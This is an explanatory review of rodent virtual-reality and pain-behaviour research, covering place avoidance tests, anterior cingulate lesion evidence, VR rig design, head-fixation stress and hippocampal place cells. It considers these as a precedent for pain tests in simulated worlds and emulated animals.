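# Virtual-reality experiments on live rodents as a precedent for pain tests in simulated worlds

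## What place avoidance and trade-off tests say about pain

Virtual-reality experiments on rodents put a mouse or rat on a treadmill or ball and show it a scene that moves as it runs. The animal is usually head-fixed, meaning a small plate on its skull holds it in place, so it can run but cannot turn its head or leave. Neuroscientists use these set-ups, called VR rigs, mostly to study how the brain represents space. Many laboratories also give the animal water at some point along a virtual corridor, and some punish it there with an electric shock or a puff of air.

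Pain researchers use conditioned place avoidance to test whether an animal stays away from a place where something unpleasant happened earlier, and motivational trade-off tests to check whether it accepts more of an unpleasant event for a larger reward than for a smaller one. They normally run both on freely moving animals in real boxes. It is unsettled whether the results would mean the same in a simulated world, or with an emulated animal (a computer model meant to reproduce an animal's nervous system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour). The virtual-reality experiments with rodents on treadmills are a partial precedent, because in most of them only the place was virtual, and the shocks, air puffs and water were real.

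### Nociception, pain and the withdrawal reflex

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli. Pain is an experience, and nociception can occur without it. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. In its notes to this 2020 definition, the IASP distinguishes pain from nociception and warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, an explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, the central change in 2020 was to drop wording that relied on a person's ability to describe the experience. The change matters for rats because they cannot describe anything. According to another of the notes, listed in *What is pain?* from the Canadian hospital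 group LHSC, speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then permits exceptions. They would prefer to tie pain to nociception. The difference matters for simulated punishers, which are unpleasant virtual events that an experimenter uses to teach avoidance. They put no physical stimulus on the body, so they damage no tissue and may not set off nociception. The IASP definition leaves room for such events to cause pain, while a definition that required nociception might not.

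For most of the history of laboratory pain research, the usual measure was a reflex. The experimenter heats or presses a rat's paw and records how much heat or force makes the rat pull it away. This is weak evidence of pain because the spinal cord can produce the withdrawal without input from the brain, although the brain does adjust the reflex. The withdrawal shows that the nervous system detected the heat or pressure, but not whether the rat minded it.

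The reflex does not measure the affective component of pain, meaning its unpleasantness as distinct from its location and intensity. Fuchs, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, review several lines of evidence that the two can be separated in humans. Much of it involves the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the front half of each hemisphere. Surgeons have cut or removed parts of this region, or the fibres running through it, to treat intractable pain. Patients can still say where a painful stimulus is, but they react to it with less distress. In one series, 22 of 35 patients with pain from terminal cancer and 48 of 77 with pain from other causes obtained significant relief. Hypnosis gives a similar result. When Rainville and colleagues used suggestion to make a painful stimulus less unpleasant, subjects rated its unpleasantness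 lower but its intensity the same. Blood flow changed in the anterior cingulate but not in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the location of stimuli.

### Conditioned place avoidance in a real box

Place conditioning came into pain research from the study of drugs. If a rat spends more time in a compartment where it once received a drug, the drug was presumably rewarding, and if it spends less time there, presumably aversive. Pain researchers replaced the drug with a painful stimulus. Many papers call the resulting avoidance conditioned place aversion.

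Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, give a clear version of the procedure. Their box was 72 cm long and had three connected compartments that looked and felt different from one another. The test took four days:

1. On the first day the rat roamed all three compartments for 15 minutes while the experimenters recorded the time it spent in each.
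2. On the second day they shut it in the left or right compartment, chosen at random, for 45 minutes.
3. On the third day they injected formalin, an irritant, into a hind paw and shut the rat in the opposite compartment for 45 minutes.
4. On the fourth day the rat roamed freely again for 15 minutes, with no injection.

The score is the time in the paired compartment before conditioning minus the time there afterwards:

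avoidance score = T(before) − T(after)

A positive score means that the rat now spends less time where it was in pain. In this experiment, the formalin rats' time in the paired compartment fell from 359.1 seconds to 239.6, a score of 119.5 seconds out of a possible 900. Rats without formalin also spent slightly less time there, falling from 313.1 seconds to 285.9, a score of 27.2. The result depends on the comparison with this control group, because an animal can lose interest in a compartment for reasons unrelated to pain.

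Unlike simpler tests, this one ends with a session on the fourth day in which nothing painful happens, so the rat must be acting on something it learned. Any soreness left in the paw from the day before would be the same in all three compartments, so soreness alone cannot explain why the rat prefers one to another.

Laboratories have since shortened the procedure. Zhang, Manders and colleagues (2017), in *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, ran it in three ten-minute phases and used a laser aimed at the hind paw instead of formalin. They marked the two chambers with different smells, cherry and mint. The rats withdrew the paw less than 5% of the time from a weak beam, and every time from both a medium and a strong beam. Counting withdrawals therefore could not distinguish the two painful intensities, although the rats withdrew faster from the strong beam. After conditioning,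 the rats spent less time in the chamber where they had received the strong beam and more time in the one where they had received the weak beam.

A close relative of this test omits the final, painless phase. LaBuda and Fuchs introduced it in 2000, and Fuchs and colleagues describe the method and its results. The rat has one hind paw that is abnormally sensitive because of a nerve injury or an injected inflammatory agent, and it can move between the dark and light halves of a chamber. The experimenter presses the sensitive paw whenever the rat is in the dark half and the normal paw whenever it is in the light half. Control rats spent about 20–40% of the time in the light. Rats with a sensitive paw spent 60–100% of the time there, even though rats normally prefer the dark. Strictly speaking, this is real-time place avoidance, because the experimenter measures the rat's choice while the unpleasant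 event is still happening. The test requires less memory than the four-day version, so it provides less evidence about what the animal remembers.

### The evidence that avoidance tracks unpleasantness

A rat that avoids a place has done more than withdraw a paw, but this alone doesn't show that avoidance measures how unpleasant the pain was. The best evidence for that comes from damage to the anterior cingulate. If this region makes pain unpleasant in rats, as it seems to in humans, destroying it should reduce avoidance without changing immediate reactions to injury.

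Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001), in *The affective component of pain in rodents*, sought the first causal evidence that the anterior cingulate contributes to the aversiveness of pain. They combined formalin injections with place conditioning, which let them measure both learned avoidance and the lifting, licking and flinching of the injected paw in one experiment. Destroying neurons in the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate reduced the avoidance but not the paw responses. Destroying neurons in the caudal (rear) part did not reduce avoidance, so the rostral result was probably not a general effect of brain damage. They concluded that neurons in the rostral part are necessary for the aversiveness of a painful stimulus.

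Yi and colleagues, in a study mainly about electro-acupuncture, repeated the comparison in rats that received none. After sham surgery, rats cut their time in the formalin compartment from 304.9 seconds to 183.7, a score of 121.2. Rats with rostral cingulate damage went from 315.8 seconds to 364.9, a score of −49.1. The standard error on that last score was 63.2, so it is best read as no avoidance rather than a preference for the compartment. In the main phase of the formalin response, sham-operated rats lifted the injected left paw for 596 seconds and damaged rats for 624, a small difference. Licking fell somewhat, from 440 seconds to 363. Yi and colleagues attribute this to licking being partly a forebrain response to the unpleasantness of the injury, whereas lifting reflects processes in the paw and spinal cord. That is plausible, but it means that avoidance and paw-directed behaviour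 separate less cleanly here than in the 2001 study.

The LaBuda and Fuchs test gives a similar pattern. LaGraize and colleagues found that rats with an injured spinal nerve spent 60–65% of the time in the light half of the chamber. After cingulate damage this fell to about 30%, roughly the level of controls, while the force needed to make them withdraw the paw did not change. Conversely, damage to the part of the somatosensory cortex that serves the hind paws interfered with the heightened withdrawal response but left the avoidance intact. This pair of results seems the most persuasive of those Fuchs and colleagues review, because anyone who attributes the effects to general impairment would have to explain both.

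Mice behave like rats in this respect. In the 2024 study *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, researchers killed cingulate neurons with a toxin before inflaming the paw. The mice no longer avoided the paired place, but their withdrawal thresholds did not differ significantly from those of inflamed mice with intact brains. Some drugs have a similar effect. The review *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* cites timolol and clonidine, which suppressed place avoidance at doses too low to reduce responses to the painful stimulus itself.

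Fuchs and colleagues consider, but mostly reject, the alternative explanation that rats with cingulate damage feel the pain as badly as ever but cannot learn where it happened. Memory problems usually follow damage further back in the cingulate, and rats with anterior damage still learn a visual discrimination. When hungry, they also press a bar for food more often than controls do.

Gao and colleagues found in 2004 that cingulate damage reduced rats' avoidance of a place where they had received formalin, but did not alter their avoidance of a place where they had received foot shocks. This is a stronger reply to the learning objection, since the damaged rats could evidently learn to avoid a place. It is also the most awkward finding for the test, because it suggests that avoidance of a shocked place may not depend on the anterior cingulate at all. In that case, the evidence that place avoidance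 tracks unpleasantness may not carry over to shocks. Fuchs and colleagues note that older studies did find impaired shock avoidance after cingulate damage, and they call the reason for Gao's result unknown.

One suggestion is that the anterior cingulate cortex handles lasting pain but not brief pain. In an experiment by Vaccarino and Melzack, which *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* discusses, a local anaesthetic in the fibre bundle beneath the cingulate reduced formalin pain but not shock pain. However, Zhang and colleagues' laser pulses were brief, and the same group could regulate the resulting avoidance by controlling cingulate neurons with light, so duration is probably not the full explanation. It is also unclear what each part of the region does. *Regional differences within the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in the Generation versus Suppression* (2020) measured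 the cries rats give after a brief tail shock, and found that the caudal part promoted the expression of unpleasantness while the rostral part helped to suppress it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 result, though the two studies used different painful stimuli and measured different behaviours.

Virtual-reality experiments usually punish animals with shocks and air puffs, but the best evidence that place avoidance reflects the unpleasantness of pain comes from studies of formalin, inflammation and nerve injury. A mouse that avoids the site of a shock may do so because the shock was unpleasant, because it is afraid, or both, and studies of the cingulate cortex have not yet settled which.

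### The trade-off test and the parts that both tests share

A motivational trade-off test is another way to look for the unpleasantness of pain. The animal, usually hungry or thirsty, can get food or water only by accepting a punisher, such as a shock, and the experimenter varies the size of the reward, the punisher or both. A fixed reflex would produce the same response to a given shock whatever the reward. If the animal instead accepts a stronger shock for a larger reward, and gives up sooner when the reward is small, then something in it is weighing the punisher against the reward. The unpleasantness of pain is a natural candidate for what is weighed against the reward, but a simple controller could weigh two numbers without feeling anything. The main further question is how to tell such weighing from a mere loss of vigour.

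Both tests break down into the same parts, and a simulation can replace each of them separately:

- The place. In a box this means walls, floor and smell. A VR rig typically offers a picture, with no cherry or mint and the same treadmill underfoot throughout.
- The punisher, such as formalin, heat, pressure on a sore paw or a shock. Researchers can simulate it by showing a threat on a display or by activating nerve cells directly.
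- The reward, which is food or water in a trade-off test. Plain place avoidance has no separate reward, unless one counts the dark half of LaBuda and Fuchs's chamber.
- The body, which supplies both the paw that hurts and the legs that carry the animal away. Head-fixing leaves the body real but removes some of its options, so avoidance has to take another form, such as stopping short of a zone or running through it faster.
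- The brain, which does the learning and the weighing. Only an emulated animal replaces this part, and the cingulate evidence would then apply only if the emulation reproduced whatever the cingulate contributes.

When a simulation replaces any part of a test, the test remains valid only if it still measures what researchers built it to measure, which for place avoidance is the unpleasantness of pain. Similar behaviour is not enough to show this, since a mouse could avoid a stretch of virtual corridor for reasons unrelated to unpleasantness. The lesion studies suggest a stricter check, which is to damage or silence the anterior cingulate and see whether avoidance of the virtual place disappears while the reflexes survive. Given Gao's result, shock avoidance might fail this check even in a real box, so the virtual test would have to be compared with a real box that uses the same punisher.

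## How a virtual track works and what rodents learn on it

Virtual reality depends on a closed loop, in which the animal's running changes the picture and the picture guides its running. Thurley and Ayaz, in *Virtual reality systems for rodents*, regard this loop as the essence of the method.

### The closed loop

Most rigs use a light polystyrene ball that floats on compressed air, so that a mouse standing on top can turn it with little effort. Isaacson, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *MouseGoggles*, describe a typical one. Their ball is 20 cm across, and two optical sensors track its rotation. A small computer works out how far the mouse has run since the last reading, multiplies that distance by a number called the gain, and adds the result to the mouse's position in the virtual corridor. It then redraws the corridor as it would look from the new position. For a straight track the rule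 is:

x(new) = x(old) + g × d

Here x is the position along the track, d is the distance the mouse has run on the ball since the last update, and g is the gain. Isaacson and colleagues set the gain to 1, so a metre of running moved the mouse a metre down the corridor. With a gain of 0.5, the mouse would have had to run two metres to move that far. The gain matters in any avoidance test because it sets how far the animal must run to leave a place.

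The virtual track was 1.5 m long. When a mouse reached the 1.46 m mark, the computer teleported it back to 0.04 m to start a new lap. The program fixed the mouse's heading straight down the corridor, so the mouse could run forwards, back up or stop, but could not turn round. If it kept running, it reached the same spot again on the next lap. Isaacson and colleagues discarded the data from any lap that took longer than 60 seconds. This rule is sensible in a reward experiment, but in an avoidance experiment it would discard the laps on which mice stopped short of a punished zone, which are the laps the experimenter most wants to see.

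The system draws 80 frames a second, or one every 12.5 milliseconds, but the display can take up to 130 milliseconds to respond to a movement of the ball. A mouse running at 20 cm a second would cover 2.6 cm in that time. This is small compared with reward zones half a metre long, but it could matter for a punished zone only a few centimetres wide. Isaacson and colleagues warn that the delay may be too long for experiments that respond to fast events such as eye movements. Thurley and Ayaz, writing in 2016, had found no study of how much lag a rodent notices.

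Experimenters can also deliberately break the link between an animal's running and the scene it sees. In *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging*, mice first ran along a virtual tunnel that moved as they ran, then saw the same scene replayed regardless of what they did. A replay like this would be a useful control in an avoidance test. If a mouse slows down near a punished zone even when its running no longer moves the scene, it is probably reacting to the picture, and the slowing is poor evidence that it is trying to stay away from the zone.

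### Screens, headsets and restraint

Rodents see much more of their surroundings at once than people do, so the display has to wrap around them. Many laboratories project the scene onto a curved screen. *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons* describes one that spans 270 degrees horizontally, and the one used for the replay experiments covers about 240 by 100 degrees. Computer monitors are simpler. *The Impact of Visual Cues, Reward, and Motor Feedback* used two, set at a right angle in front of the mouse, which together covered most of its field of view.

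These displays usually stand 10 to 30 cm from the eyes, so the mouse can also see the water spout and any cameras or microscope parts in the way. Isaacson and colleagues replaced the screen with a headset made of two small round displays, each behind a lens that sits about a millimetre from the eye. It covers 230 degrees horizontally and 140 vertically. Its horizontal view is no wider than a good projector's, but its picture reaches 85 degrees above the horizon, against 64 for the group's own projector rig, and it hides the equipment around the mouse. This seems to affect how mice respond to the scene, since nearly all of them startled at a dark disc that swooped towards them in the headset and none did at first with the projector. The headset also covers some of the whiskers, which mice use to feel their way. Two rival designs, Moculus and iMRSIV, can show a wider field but need more exact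 alignment with the eye.

Most rigs simulate only what the animal sees. Thurley and Ayaz knew of no rodent VR system that used odours, but one system simulated touch by moving walls on either side of the mouse closer or further away as it steered. Mice used their whiskers to follow the turns of this invisible corridor without training.

Laboratories also restrain the animals in different ways. Some fix the head because many ways of recording from neurons need the brain to stay still. Others use a harness that leaves the head free, and some harnesses let the animal turn its whole body. All of these methods create some conflict between the senses. When a head-fixed mouse runs, it sees itself moving forward, but the balance organs in its inner ear register no movement. The conflict changes the firing of place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.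 Letting the animal turn its body removes part of the conflict, but Thurley and Ayaz point out that it may then also use the real room to orient itself.

### Thirst, habituation and stress

Experimenters restrict a mouse's water to give it a reason to run down a virtual corridor. *Procedures for Behavioral Experiments in Head-Fixed Mice*, a laboratory guide, calls this critical to motivating the animals. Isaacson and colleagues gave their mice 1.2 ml of water a day, starting three days before training, and added more when needed to keep each mouse above 85% of its earlier body weight. The mice could earn drops of water on the track.

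Barkus, Bergmann and colleagues (2022), in *Refinements to rodent head fixation and fluid/food control for neuroscience*, explain why water is a more common reward than food. Experimenters can give it in tiny measured amounts, while a head-fixed animal has trouble chewing pellets, and chewing takes time away from other trials. Barkus and colleagues wrote for a working group convened by the NC3Rs, a British body that promotes gentler methods and alternatives to animal experiments. In their survey, 24 of the 35 head-fixation users who answered the question (69%) also controlled fluids, and 15 of 34 (44%) controlled food. The choice can affect results, since *Food and water restriction lead to differential learning behaviors* reports differences between hungry and thirsty mice on the same visual task. In a trade-off test, the value of the reward therefore depends partly on how thirsty the experimenter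 has made the animal.

The other preparation is habituation, getting the animal used to the apparatus before the experiment. Isaacson and colleagues gave their mice at least a day in the test room and five days on the treadmill with no display, then ten minutes with a plain grey picture.

Barkus and colleagues describe head fixation as generally aversive to rodents, and say that restraint without proper habituation raises heart rate and stress hormones. Juczewski, Koussa and colleagues (2020), in *Stress and behavioral correlates in the head-fixed method*, measured how well mice habituate to head fixation. They fixed mice by the head for two hours a day over 25 days and took blood every five days to measure corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. The mice saw no virtual scene. They stood in a light container that floated on air and slid about as they walked.

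After the first session, the head-fixed mice had 210.9 nanograms of corticosterone per millilitre of blood, about nine times the 24.2 in control mice. The first significant fall came at day 10, when the level was about 53% of its starting value. By day 25 it was 35%, and in the animals Juczewski and colleagues followed beyond that point, the difference from controls was no longer significant. However, that comparison involved only four mice in each group, and the head-fixed ones still averaged 69.7, nearly three times the control level on day 1. Five days after the sessions ended, the level had dropped to 32.0, so head fixation still seems to have been somewhat stressful after 25 days.

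Head fixation had only small lasting effects on behaviour. The head-fixed mice did no worse than controls in an open arena, a raised maze or a forced swim, although they lost a little weight while controls gained a little. When Juczewski and colleagues offered both plain water and weak sugar solution, the controls drank significantly different amounts of the two, but the head-fixed mice did not. The two groups' preference scores did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that head fixation makes sugar water less appealing. Such an effect would matter in experiments that use sugar water as the reward.

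Less reassuringly, in *Repeated stress gradually impairs auditory processing and perception*, mice restrained for half an hour a day for a week showed no sign of habituation in their corticosterone. The restraint was designed to cause stress, so the result probably overstates what happens on a treadmill. Freedom to move seems to help. *Longitudinal resting-state fMRI of awake mice during habituation*, a brain-imaging study, cites earlier findings that mice whose paws can move are less stressed. But if stress hormone falls as slowly as it did in Juczewski and colleagues' experiment, a mouse would only just have reached the first clear drop after five days on a treadmill and five days of training.

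The stress, like the soreness in the rat's paw, is the same everywhere on the track, so it cannot by itself explain why a mouse avoids one stretch. But it could distort an avoidance test, for example by making the mouse less willing to run anywhere.

### Finding a rewarded place

Thurley and Ayaz credit the first true VR system for rodents to Hölscher and colleagues in 2005. Earlier attempts to get rats to treat computer screens as a space they could move through had failed, and Hölscher's group thought theirs succeeded because the display was panoramic. Their rats ran through a large virtual space with cylinders hanging from the ceiling in a regular grid, and received sugar water whenever they went underneath one. The rats learned to run from cylinder to cylinder, and a similar experiment in a smaller, real arena gave comparable results. This showed that rats will steer towards something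 that exists only on a screen. It was little test of their memory for places, because they could see the cylinders and were rewarded at every one.

The MouseGoggles experiment tested memory more directly. Isaacson and colleagues divided the corridor walls into three sections with different patterns, and put a tall black tower near the 0.9 m mark as a landmark. Five mice got their reward at 0.5 m and five others at 1.0 m. Training took five days, with 40 laps a day:

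- On days 1 and 2 the reward came automatically when the mouse reached the right place.
- On day 3 it came automatically for three laps. After that the mouse had to lick within 0.25 m of the place to get it.
- Days 4 and 5 followed the same rule, except that a random 20% of laps carried no reward at all.

The laps without reward are the real test because there was no water to prompt licking. They serve the same purpose as the painless fourth day in place conditioning. Across the ten mice, a median of 46.3% of licks fell in the zone around the rewarded place and 28.6% in the control zone. Each zone took up 35.7% of the usable track, so random licking would have put that share of licks in each. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.02). Because the two groups had different reward places, a general liking for one of the wall patterns cannot explain the difference.

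But the effect is modest. More than half of the licks fell outside the correct half-metre zone. Five days of training seem to teach mice roughly where on a virtual track they get a reward. Testing whether they avoid a short punished stretch would probably require longer training or more distinctive surroundings.

### When licking and steering disagree

In a straight corridor the mouse cannot choose a direction, so the MouseGoggles result is based only on licking. *Multisensory Control of Multimodal Behavior* (Cushman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2013) used an open virtual space to record both where rats went and where they licked. The rats, harnessed but not head-fixed, ran on a ball inside a wraparound display with seven loudspeakers. A sensor on the sugar-water tube registered their licks.

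Their task was a version of the Morris water maze. In the original, a rat swims in a tub of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and over repeated trials it learns the platform's position from features of the room. The virtual version had a round table, one metre in radius, in the middle of a room with pictures on the walls and sounds from four directions. The rat received sugar water in an unmarked zone on the table, at first 30 cm in radius. It began each trial from one of four random starting points, so it could not rely on repeating the same path.

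Six rats learned the task quickly, and their search time and the distance they ran levelled off within three sessions. When Cushman and colleagues later switched the reward off for four and a half minutes, the rats still searched mainly in the correct quarter of the table. Over training they also licked closer to the hidden zone, and their lick rate fell to 27% of its starting value. Thurley and Ayaz note that the virtual version removes the aversive motivation of the real maze, where a rat is trying to get out of the water. The rats in the virtual maze were looking for sugar water instead.

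Cushman and colleagues then tested which cues the rats were using. The rats found the zone as well as before without the sounds, but searched more or less at random without the pictures. They may have failed to use the sounds because the pictures had distracted them from learning the sounds, or because four sounds at once were confusing. So the researchers trained five of the rats on two new tasks, one with only two distant sounds and the other with only two distant visual cues in the same positions.

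With visual cues, the rats went straight to the correct quarter from every starting point and spent 59.6% of their time there. With sounds, they spent 23.9% of their time there, no more than chance, and took about twice as long to reach the zone (36.7 seconds against 19.0). They ran in circles at a fixed distance from the table's edge instead of steering to the zone. But in both tasks they licked more often in the correct quarter than elsewhere, at 0.22 checks a second with sounds and 0.20 with visual cues. Their licking also carried about as much information about distance from the reward with sounds (0.152 bits) as with visual cues (0.149 bits).

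The rats could apparently use the sounds to tell when they were near the reward, but they did not use them to get there. Cushman and colleagues suggest that separate memory systems may control navigation and reward checking. Alternatively, they suggest, a single memory may serve both, but the rat needs to be more certain before it runs somewhere than before it licks, because a wrong run wastes far more energy. A third possibility is that circling worked well enough, since a rat that circles at the right distance will eventually cross the reward zone and needs to lick only when the sounds seem right. Cushman and colleagues enlarged the table and shrank the zone to make circling less effective, but the rats kept circling. The experiment used five rats and always ran the sound task first, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

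All three have the same practical consequence for avoidance tests. An animal that fails to stay away from a punished virtual place may still have learned what happens there. Cushman and colleagues' rats would seem to have learned nothing from the sounds if judged only by where they spent their time, as in place conditioning, but their licking shows that they did learn.

On a straight track, the choice of measure could mislead in either direction. Suppose a thirsty mouse stops licking in a punished stretch but runs through it at its usual speed. An experimenter who counted licks would report that it had learned to expect the punisher, while one who measured time in the zone would report no avoidance. If the energy-cost explanation is right, a change in where the animal goes is the more demanding measure and better evidence that it minds the punisher. But if water is available in that stretch,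 a mouse that holds back its licks also gives up a drink.

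## How the hippocampus maps a virtual track

An animal can avoid a punished stretch of corridor only if its brain distinguishes that stretch from the rest, and on most virtual tracks it can do so only by sight. Rodents remember places largely with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and seem to use it for virtual places too. Sato, Kawano and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampus-Dependent Goal Localization by Head-Fixed Mice in Virtual Reality*, found that head-fixed mice need the dorsal (upper) hippocampus to learn and recall where a goal lies in a virtual environment.

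### Place cells and how researchers record them

Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so the combination of cells firing at a given moment indicates where the animal is. When the surroundings change, a place cell may fire more or less strongly, fire in a different location or stop firing. Neuroscientists call this remapping.

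Researchers record place cells with fine wire electrodes, which pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, or with a microscope. To use a microscope, they make the neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, and view them through a window implanted above the hippocampus. This method records many cells at once. In *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, researchers imaged about 1,000 neurons at a time while mice ran down an 8 m virtual corridor. The place fields covered the whole corridor and were densest around the visual landmarks.

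To find a cell's field, the experimenter divides the track into short stretches and calculates how fast the cell fires in each. Spatial information, a common summary of these rates, measures in bits how much one spike narrows down the animal's position. A cell that fired evenly over half of the track and nowhere else would score 1 bit, and one that fired evenly over only a quarter would score 2.

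### A straight track

In *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity* (2013), Ravassard, Kees and colleagues tested whether place cells behave the same way on real and virtual tracks. Six rats ran along a 2.2 m track in a room with a different picture on each wall, or along a virtual copy of it. In the virtual version, a harness held the rat's body in place, and the computer turned the scene around at the end of each run.

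Before each session, Ravassard and colleagues recorded the rats in a sleep box to see which neurons their electrodes could pick up. Of these neurons, 45.5% were active on the real track and only 20.4% on the virtual one. The cells active on the virtual track fired nearly as fast as those on the real track (2.71 spikes a second against 3.06), and 96% of them carried significant spatial information, against 99% on the real track. But their fields were 26% wider, averaging 55.8 cm against 44.3, and they carried 22% less spatial information (1.23 bits against 1.58). That drop is roughly the difference between a cell that fires evenly over a third of the track and one that fires evenly over 43% of it.

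The gap may be smaller in mice. In *An Intranet of Things approach for adaptable control*, researchers classified 34.9% of imaged hippocampal neurons as place cells in virtual reality and 44.9% on a treadmill with a real belt. But they counted the cells differently, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

Ravassard and colleagues also found that some cells encoded different information on the virtual track. About 40% of the cells in each world fired substantially in both running directions. On the real track, these cells fired at about the same spot whichever way the rat ran. On the virtual track, they tended to fire after the rat had run the same distance from its starting point. A cell that fired 60 cm from the left end as the rat ran right would tend to fire 60 cm from the right end on the way back, a metre from the first spot.

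When the researchers recorded the same cells in the real and virtual worlds, the cells' place fields were in unrelated positions, even though the pictures on the walls were nearly identical. A rat that learned to avoid one end of a real room might therefore not avoid the same end of a virtual copy.

### Open arenas

On a straight track, the rat repeats the same run. An open arena is closer to a conditioning box, because the animal can reach any spot from many directions. In *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality*, Aghajan, Acharya and Moore (2015) compared a round platform 2 m across with a virtual copy. Again, the harness let the rats move their heads but not turn their bodies.

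The map was much worse in the virtual arena than on the straight track. While the rats foraged at random, spatial information averaged 0.33 bits in the virtual arena and 1.35 in the real one. A cell could score 0.33 by firing evenly over four-fifths of the platform. The cells' maps were also unstable, as the score for how well a cell's maps from the two halves of a session matched fell from 0.63 in the real arena to 0.26 in the virtual one.

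Despite this, the rats quickly learned to avoid the edge of the virtual platform, which they could only see, and avoided it about as much as the real one. Rats in the same apparatus also found the hidden reward zone in Cushman and colleagues' virtual water maze. An animal can evidently avoid or find a virtual place in a set-up where individual place cells give little indication of where it is. Aghajan and colleagues suggest that a large enough group of weakly tuned cells may still supply accurate information.

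The researchers then changed the task. When a hanging pillar marked the reward and appeared at random positions, the score barely improved, to 0.39 bits. When the pillars appeared in turn at two or three fixed positions, so that the rats repeated the same routes, the score rose to 1.11 bits.

Aronov and Tank (2014), in *Engagement of neural circuits underlying 2D spatial navigation*, obtained good maps without fixed routes. Their harness let the rat turn its whole body on the ball, inside a screen that surrounded it. They recorded 2,093 neurons of the type that includes place cells, and 52.9% were place cells in a virtual square arena. From the activity of 45 neurons, a computer could estimate the rat's position with a typical error of less than 20% of the arena's width. They also found the other cell types that neuroscientists associate with navigation, including grid cells, which fire at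 regularly spaced points across an arena. These points were about 2.5 times farther apart than in real arenas.

The researchers also moved rats between virtual arenas. Two were squares of the same size with different wall patterns, floors and corner objects. Hippocampal cells tended to fire in the same relative positions in both, although many fired faster in one than in the other. The correlation between the firing maps from the two squares was 0.67, no lower than for repeated visits to the same square. In a circular arena with different objects, many cells fired elsewhere or not at all, and the correlation with the squares fell to 0.41.

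The results in mice are intermediate. In *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (2018), Chen, King and colleagues used a head holder that rotates horizontally, so a mouse could turn but not tilt or lift its head. They classified 185 of 231 cells as place cells in the virtual arena and 179 in the real one. Place fields in the virtual arena were 1.44 times larger and carried less spatial information, and the cells' firing depended more on which way the mouse was facing. The mice also learned to run to an unmarked reward location.

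The journal's reviewers objected that the mice had always visited the virtual arena first, and that it had many visual cues, while the real one was surrounded by curtains and had only one. Chen and colleagues responded with recordings in which real sessions came both before and after virtual ones, and with others in visually similar arenas. The differences between the virtual and real arenas largely held up. But in the reordered recordings, fewer cells qualified as grid cells in the virtual arena than in the real one (24 against 43). This had not been a clear problem before.

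### The dispute over the missing senses

A rat running on a ball lacks the inner-ear signals of forward movement and the changes in smell and texture it would meet on a real floor. Researchers disagree about which of these missing cues harms the hippocampal map most.

From the comparison between Aghajan's rats and Aronov and Tank's, the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, seems to be involved in mapping. Rats that could turn their bodies, and so received normal signals about rotation, had good maps of open arenas, while rats that could not turn had poor ones. The theta rhythm, a regular wave of electrical activity in the hippocampus, also suggests a vestibular role. It was 8.7% slower on Ravassard and colleagues' virtual track than on the real one, and earlier work had linked its frequency to vestibular input. Chen and colleagues suggest that fields expand in virtual reality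 because the mouse gets signals of forward movement from its eyes and legs but not from its inner ear.

Aghajan and colleagues reject a purely vestibular explanation because their rats' maps recovered on the fixed routes, where vestibular signals were equally poor. They propose that a location acquires a stable map when the same combination of cues occurs there on every visit. On a real floor, a particular smell and texture always accompany a particular view. In the open virtual arena nothing reliably accompanies the view, but on a fixed route the rat reaches each point after the same number of steps and at a similar speed.

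On this account, Aronov and Tank's rats had good maps because turning their bodies paired the virtual view with another consistent cue. Aghajan and colleagues suggest that this cue could have been the real room, whose sounds and smells would reach the rat from the matching direction. Aronov and Tank's data count against this. They rotated the virtual scene relative to the room throughout each session, making a full turn every 30 minutes, and 79% of place cells carried significantly more information about the virtual position than about the real one. Only 4 of 1,296 cells showed the reverse. The room did have some influence at the start of a session. In 36 pairs of sessions the researchers changed the scene's starting orientation by more than 45 degrees, and in 14 of those pairs the place fields at first lined up better with the room than with the virtual scene.

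The other version is that the signal that agrees with the view is the rat's internal sense of direction, which turning keeps up to date. A scene that rotates by a fifth of a degree per second would hardly disturb that agreement, so the rotation data do not rule this version out. Aronov and Tank say they do not know whether body rotation is necessary. Settling the matter would require running the same rats in the same arena with the harness locked and unlocked.

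Smell and touch probably matter as well. Ravassard and colleagues note that vestibular signals are the same in both directions along a real track, so they cannot explain why cells there fire at one position whichever way the rat runs. Smells and textures along the track are a better candidate, since adding them strengthened this kind of firing in earlier experiments. However, the hippocampus can form a map without them, and also without vision. Radvansky and Dombeck (2018), in *An olfactory virtual reality system for mice*, built a virtual environment out of odours and found place cells similar to those in real and visual virtual environments.

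Part of the problem may be that many virtual corridors are visually dull. Bourboulou, Marti and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic control of hippocampal spatial coding resolution by local visual cues*, placed virtual objects at particular points along a mouse's track and found more place cells near them, with smaller and more stable fields. Adding such objects is an easy way to improve an avoidance experiment. A more thorough way is to keep the head fixed and move a real environment around the animal. Stuart, Palacios-Filardo and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal-dependent navigation in head-fixed mice using a floating real-world environment*, did this with a lightweight cage that floats on air, and reported intact place cell activity.

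### Changing behaviour through place cells

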